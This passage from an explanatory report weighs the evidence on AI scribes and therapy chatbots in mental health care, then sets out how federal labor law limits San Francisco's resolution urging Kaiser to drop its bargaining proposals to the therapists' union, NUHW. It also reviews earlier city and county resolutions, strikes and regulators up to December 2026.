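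*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that the share of clinicians with burnout at six health systems fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days with the software. This result was also widely reported, but it is weaker evidence because the study had no comparison group. Clinicians may have felt better for a month because they expected a new tool to help.

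The software also makes mistakes. In the academic trial, physicians had to correct clinically significant errors in some drafts. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* lists omissions, invented content and trouble with accents among the problems that need more research.

None of these studies focused on psychotherapy, where there are reasons to expect different results. A therapy session may touch on many subjects that do not belong in a medical record. A draft note could also be accurate word for word but misleading about what was important, for example if it recorded a joke about death as a suicidal statement or left out a hesitation that worried the therapist. Patients might also hold back when software is recording, which could affect treatment even if every note were correct. Studies of physicians provide little evidence about this.

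### Do these tools widen access to care?

Automated intake can bring in people who would not otherwise ask for help. *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19* cites a finding by Habicht and colleagues that a self-referral chatbot increased referrals to England's Talking Therapies services, especially among groups such as bisexual and non-binary people. People from gender minorities particularly valued not having to deal with a human, because they could seek help without fear of judgment.

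This seems to contradict Tianna Lui, the Kaiser therapist who told the supervisors that triage without a human makes it harder for LGBTQ+ patients to find a suitable clinician. Both could be right, because a chatbot may make it easier to ask for help while a person may be better at finding the right therapist. Kaiser could offer patients both a chatbot and a person.

However, if easier access increases referrals but the number of therapists stays the same, patients may only wait longer. Waits did not lengthen in the services using Limbic Access that Rollwage and colleagues studied, perhaps because clinicians began each assessment with more information and needed less time.

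Therapy chatbots could add treatment capacity. Almost three-quarters of Therabot's users were getting no other treatment, and they could use it in the middle of the night. But these users had volunteered by answering an advertisement for an app. Patients who ask for a therapist may be less willing to use a chatbot if their health plan assigns them one instead. Even among volunteers in the Kai trial, 39 percent had stopped using the chatbot by the twelfth week.

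If Kaiser offered a chatbot in addition to its present therapists, patients with mild symptoms could get help sooner and therapists would have more time for others. But if it cut therapists' jobs when it introduced the chatbot, the patients most likely to lose care would be those with suicidal thoughts, bipolar disorder or psychosis. Most of the trials excluded these patients, and a chatbot is not a tested alternative for them.

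## Can a city resolution change a private labor contract?

A city resolution cannot change a private labor contract, and federal law would stop San Francisco from forcing Kaiser to drop its proposals. The city has more freedom as Kaiser's customer, though using it could be costly. After earlier resolutions about its therapists, Kaiser made its main concessions only when the therapists had been on strike for weeks or months.

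### Why Kaiser can ignore the resolution

Only Kaiser and the NUHW can agree to a contract between them. The supervisors urged Kaiser to bargain in good faith, which federal law already requires. That duty doesn't require Kaiser to drop any of its three proposals, and even the NLRB generally can't order a company to make a concession.

The supervisors were still free to give their opinion. The closest precedent is *Alameda Newspapers, Inc. v. City of Oakland* (1996), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In 1992 a company bought the Oakland Tribune and dismissed more than 400 of the paper's 600 employees. Unions began a boycott, and the Oakland City Council endorsed it. The council urged residents to stop buying the paper and cancelled about 13 city subscriptions and the city's advertising, which was worth roughly $40,000 a year.

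The company sued, and a trial judge ordered the city to stop endorsing the boycott and restore its subscriptions. The appeals court reversed. It knew of no case of a court finding that federal law barred a local government from making such a statement. San Francisco's resolution seems milder than Oakland's, since no report on it mentions a boycott.

The judges distinguished Oakland's resolution from a state law that another court had blocked. Under that law, a state agency conducted compulsory investigations of labor disputes and officially assigned blame. San Francisco's hearing was much less formal, and Kaiser's executives could decline to testify. If the supervisors had compelled them to testify and then officially assigned blame, Kaiser would have had a better case against the city.

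### What a city may not do

Federal labor law overrides, or preempts, state and local rules in two main situations. States and cities may not regulate conduct that the law protects or prohibits, because that is the National Labor Relations Board's job. They also may not interfere with methods of economic pressure, such as strikes, that Congress deliberately left to unions and employers.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Golden State Transit Corp. v. City of Los Angeles* (1986) shows how a city can break the second rule. Golden State ran about 400 Yellow Cabs, the largest fleet in Los Angeles, and needed the city to renew its franchise by March 31, 1981. Its drivers went on strike in February. A council committee had reported that the company met all the terms of its franchise, but several council members made clear that they would extend the franchise only if the company settled with the drivers.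 The company didn't settle, the council voted 11 to 1 against an extension, and the franchise expired.

The Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that the city had acted illegally. The drivers had a right to strike, and the company had a right to wait out the strike in the hope of a better deal. The city's deadline limited how long the company could wait. The city had not told the company what to put in the contract, but the court still found that the city had interfered too much.

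San Francisco would go further than Los Angeles if it used its official powers to make Kaiser withdraw specific proposals. For example, it could not withhold a building permit for a Kaiser clinic until the company dropped its demand for control over the model of care.

Governments have more freedom to set general standards. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that required certain health insurance policies to include minimum mental health benefits, even though unions and employers also bargain over benefits. California's new law on AI in clinics similarly applies whether or not the staff have a union. San Francisco could try to write its own rule for every clinic in the city, but the state already regulates health plans and professional licenses, which may leave the city little room.

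### What could San Francisco do as a customer?

A government can avoid preemption if it acts as an ordinary buyer rather than a regulator. In the leading case, *Boston Harbor* (1993), a Massachusetts agency in charge of cleaning up the harbor required its builders to accept a labor agreement that included a promise not to strike. The Supreme Court allowed this because a private owner could have made the same demand to get the work finished on time.

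The exception does not cover every government spending decision. Wisconsin once refused to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law. In 1986 the Supreme Court found that the state was regulating the companies by punishing them, not simply choosing a supplier.

California had a similar problem with a law it passed in 2000. Under the law, private employers that received more than $10,000 a year from the state could not use the money to promote or deter union organizing (Oncidi, 2004, *Chamber of Commerce of the U.S. v. Lockyer*). The Ninth Circuit ruled against the law twice, then reversed itself in 2006, and the Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal law overrode it, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber of Commerce v. Lockyer*.

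Los Angeles had more success at its airport. As Block describes in *A Narrow Preemption Exception*, the city required companies that provide services there to accept an agreement banning strikes and picketing if a union asked for one. The Ninth Circuit upheld the requirement in 2017. But a similar condition would not help Kaiser's therapists, because it would take away their right to strike.

These cases suggest the following limits for San Francisco:

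| What the city might do | Would federal labor law allow it? |
|---|---|
| Criticize Kaiser, or suggest that city employees choose another health plan | Yes, judging by the Oakland case |
| Ask for better care for the people it insures, such as an assessment by a clinician before any referral | Probably, because a private employer could ask for the same |
| Replace Kaiser with an insurer that has lower prices or shorter waits | Probably, for the same reason |
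| Refuse to renew its business until Kaiser withdraws the three proposals | Uncertain |
| Withhold a permit until Kaiser settles with the union | No, judging by the taxi case |

If the city refused to renew, Kaiser could argue that the city was using public money to influence bargaining, as Wisconsin had done. The city could reply that Oakland was allowed to take its business elsewhere during a labor dispute. But the Ninth Circuit limited that part of its decision. It protected cities at least when their boycott affects the employer no differently than an ordinary customer's boycott would.

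Oakland's advertising was worth $40,000 a year, while San Francisco and other local public employers paid Kaiser $508 million in 2025. A judge might not consider a customer of that size ordinary. But the city is a small part of Kaiser's business, and large private employers can also drop an insurer.

Asking for specific services would be safer for the city. It could require Kaiser to report waiting times for city employees separately, or to offer them a human therapist before any AI product. These terms would protect some of the patients the supervisors are worried about without mentioning the union's contract. They would not protect therapists' jobs, and Kaiser could reject the terms or charge more.

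Dropping Kaiser would also be hard on city employees. Kaiser covers 55 percent of the active and retired employees and dependents who get health benefits through the city, according to the fact sheet NUHW wrote for the supervisors. Most of these people would have to change doctors as well as insurers, because Kaiser's doctors mainly treat its own members. The union asked the supervisors to tell Kaiser to drop its proposals, but did not ask them to stop buying Kaiser coverage.

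The supervisors approved Kaiser's plan for 2027 six weeks before they passed the resolution. Their next regular chance to ask for different terms will probably come when they consider the plans for 2028.

### The resolution of 2019

San Francisco had tried to influence Kaiser's bargaining with the same union once before. On April 23, 2019, all eleven supervisors voted for the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Supporting Full Parity at Kaiser Permanente* (2019), while the union's members were voting on whether to authorize an open-ended strike. The mayor, London Breed, did not sign it, but it took effect without her signature. The supervisors wanted Kaiser to:

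- employ enough clinicians to schedule no more than one new patient for every five return appointments
- offer return appointments within ten business days, unless the clinician decided otherwise
- let a third party resolve disputes about staffing standards
- limit and eventually end the outsourcing of mental health care
- give mental health clinicians the same raises and benefits as its other union employees.

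Kaiser seems to have taken this resolution more seriously than the one in 2026. Its officials lobbied against the resolution and spoke at the meeting, according to NUHW's *SF Supervisors approve mental health resolution as political pressure builds against Kaiser*. In 2026, Kaiser sent a letter instead of attending the hearing.

The two sides had made some progress about six weeks after the vote. Kaiser Permanente's *KP-NUHW Bargaining Update* describes a session on Thursday, June 6, a date that fits 2019. Kaiser offered to withdraw a proposal on appointment booking that had upset therapists. The union preferred to keep it with changes, and Kaiser agreed to two of them. But they did not reach a settlement that day, and Kaiser did not mention the resolution. The offer may have had more to do with the therapists' objections or the threat of a strike.

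In the following years, the supervisors got some of what they had asked for. The contract that expired in 2025 included the ratio of one new patient to five returning ones, though the clause may predate the resolution. In 2021 the state legislature passed the ten-day limit on waits for follow-up appointments, which applies to other health plans too. Kaiser also hired more clinicians.

Kaiser expanded its outsourcing, the opposite of what the supervisors wanted. According to the resolution, it was already referring more than 60,000 California patients to outside therapists, and it has since added thousands of outside providers. It also remained short of staff, as state investigators found after the 2022 strike.

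The San Francisco Board of Supervisors has supported health care workers in other disputes. In a 2024 resolution, it urged the hospital CPMC to bargain in good faith with its resident physicians' union.

### Three southern counties in 2024

Three counties in Southern California criticized Kaiser over a narrower issue, the time therapists get for work outside appointments. The union says Kaiser cut this time to as little as two hours a week in Southern California shortly after agreeing to about seven hours in Northern California.

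Orange County acted first, with support from one of its Republican supervisors, according to NUHW's *Orange County Supervisors call on Kaiser to reverse cuts*. Los Angeles County followed in March 2024 with a unanimous vote, reported in NUHW's *Los Angeles Board of Supervisors passes resolution in support of Kaiser therapists* (2024). San Diego County's supervisors voted 3 to 2 on May 1 to urge Kaiser to reverse the cut and give southern therapists the same time as northern ones, according to NUHW's *San Diego Supervisors pass resolution backing Kaiser therapists*.

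The San Diego vote was the most contested. The San Diego Union-Tribune's *San Diego County board majority criticizes Kaiser mental health care policy* (2024) reports that Kaiser executive Dawn Gillam called the resolution inaccurate. She said that Kaiser had standardized the time across Southern California in 2023 and that this changed nothing in San Diego. If she was right, the supervisors were asking Kaiser to reverse a cut that had not happened in their county. Their other request, for the same hours as in Northern California, would still have made sense.

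Supervisor Jim Desmond voted against the resolution because he suspected it was a union bargaining tactic and didn't think the county should get involved. He was probably right about the tactic, since the union's members spoke in favor of the resolution and their contract was due to expire that September. But even if it was a tactic, the therapists could still have had too little time for their work.

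*County Supervisors Call for Kaiser Permanente Not to Cut Patient Time* (2024), from Supervisor Terra Lawson-Remer's office, says the cut affected the time therapists spend "with patients", but the cut was to time for emails, notes and treatment plans. The Union-Tribune reported that more than 11,000 county workers had Kaiser coverage, while Lawson-Remer's office said that number included dependents.

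None of the three resolutions had persuaded Kaiser to restore the hours by the time its southern therapists went on strike in October 2024. According to NUHW, the contract that ended the 196-day strike guarantees full-time therapists five hours a week. They had two hours before, and San Diego had asked for seven. The resolutions may have helped the strikers by showing that local officials supported them, but the strike and the mediation that ended it are more likely explanations for the increase.

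### Was San Francisco the first?

The union's claim that San Francisco was the first city to oppose Kaiser's current demands appears to be true. The three southern resolutions came from counties and concerned a different contract.

The California Democratic Party passed a related resolution in the summer of 2026, a few weeks after the union complained to regulators about Kaiser's online questionnaire. The text, published by NUHW, says AI in mental health care must support and not replace licensed clinicians' judgment. It names Kaiser as a company using AI but does not mention the contract talks, layoffs or the model of care. The party also isn't a government, so San Francisco can still claim to be first.

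As of December 5, 2026, no other city or county appears to have followed San Francisco. The union could still persuade some to do so, as it did in the south. But it has been too optimistic about this before. After the 2019 vote, NUHW said other cities and counties would probably consider similar resolutions within weeks.

### Strikes, regulators and publicity

A strike puts more direct pressure on Kaiser than a resolution does, because Kaiser has to find other clinicians or cancel appointments. But the therapists have now authorized a three-day strike, while the strikes that won major concessions lasted ten weeks in Northern California and 196 days in Southern California.

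The therapists' one-day strike in March 2026 doesn't seem to have achieved much. Kaiser's wage offer was no higher in August than in February. Kaiser offered the joint AI committee in June, perhaps partly in response to the strike, but it kept the three proposals. A three-day strike would cost Kaiser more, but the therapists would lose three days' pay. It would probably be most effective as a warning that a longer strike could follow.

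Unlike the city or the union, the DMHC can fine Kaiser and order it to change how it treats patients. If the agency decides that licensed clinicians must do the triage that telephone operators and the e-visit now do, Kaiser will need more clinicians for that work, whatever the union's contract says. It could hire them itself or pay an outside company. But the DMHC enforces patients' rights, so it has no power to make Kaiser promise that AI won't replace therapists.

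The resolution probably helps the union most through publicity. At least nine news outlets covered the July hearing, according to NUHW, and the September vote brought more coverage. Bad publicity could lead some employers or patients to choose another insurer, though there is no evidence yet that Kaiser has lost members over the dispute. Kaiser can also afford a long dispute, since its net income in 2025 was $9.3 billion, according to KQED.

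Politicians may have more influence as mediators. Darrell Steinberg, the former mayor of Sacramento, helped settle both long strikes. Kaiser and the union had to trust him enough to negotiate through him. San Francisco's supervisors would find that role harder now because all eleven have publicly sided with the union.

### The position in December 2026

Kaiser and the union had not scheduled another bargaining session when KALW reported on the resolution on September 2. There appears to have been no new session, strike or agreement between then and December 5, 2026, although the negotiators may have talked privately. Kaiser does not appear to have withdrawn any of the three proposals.

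The delay may already have cost the therapists the 4.5 percent raise that Kaiser offered for October 2026 if they ratified the contract by then. If Kaiser drops that raise and leaves the rest of the schedule unchanged, base pay would rise about 13.6 percent by October 2028 instead of 18.7 percent. Kaiser could restore the raise in a settlement, but the union would have to bargain for it.
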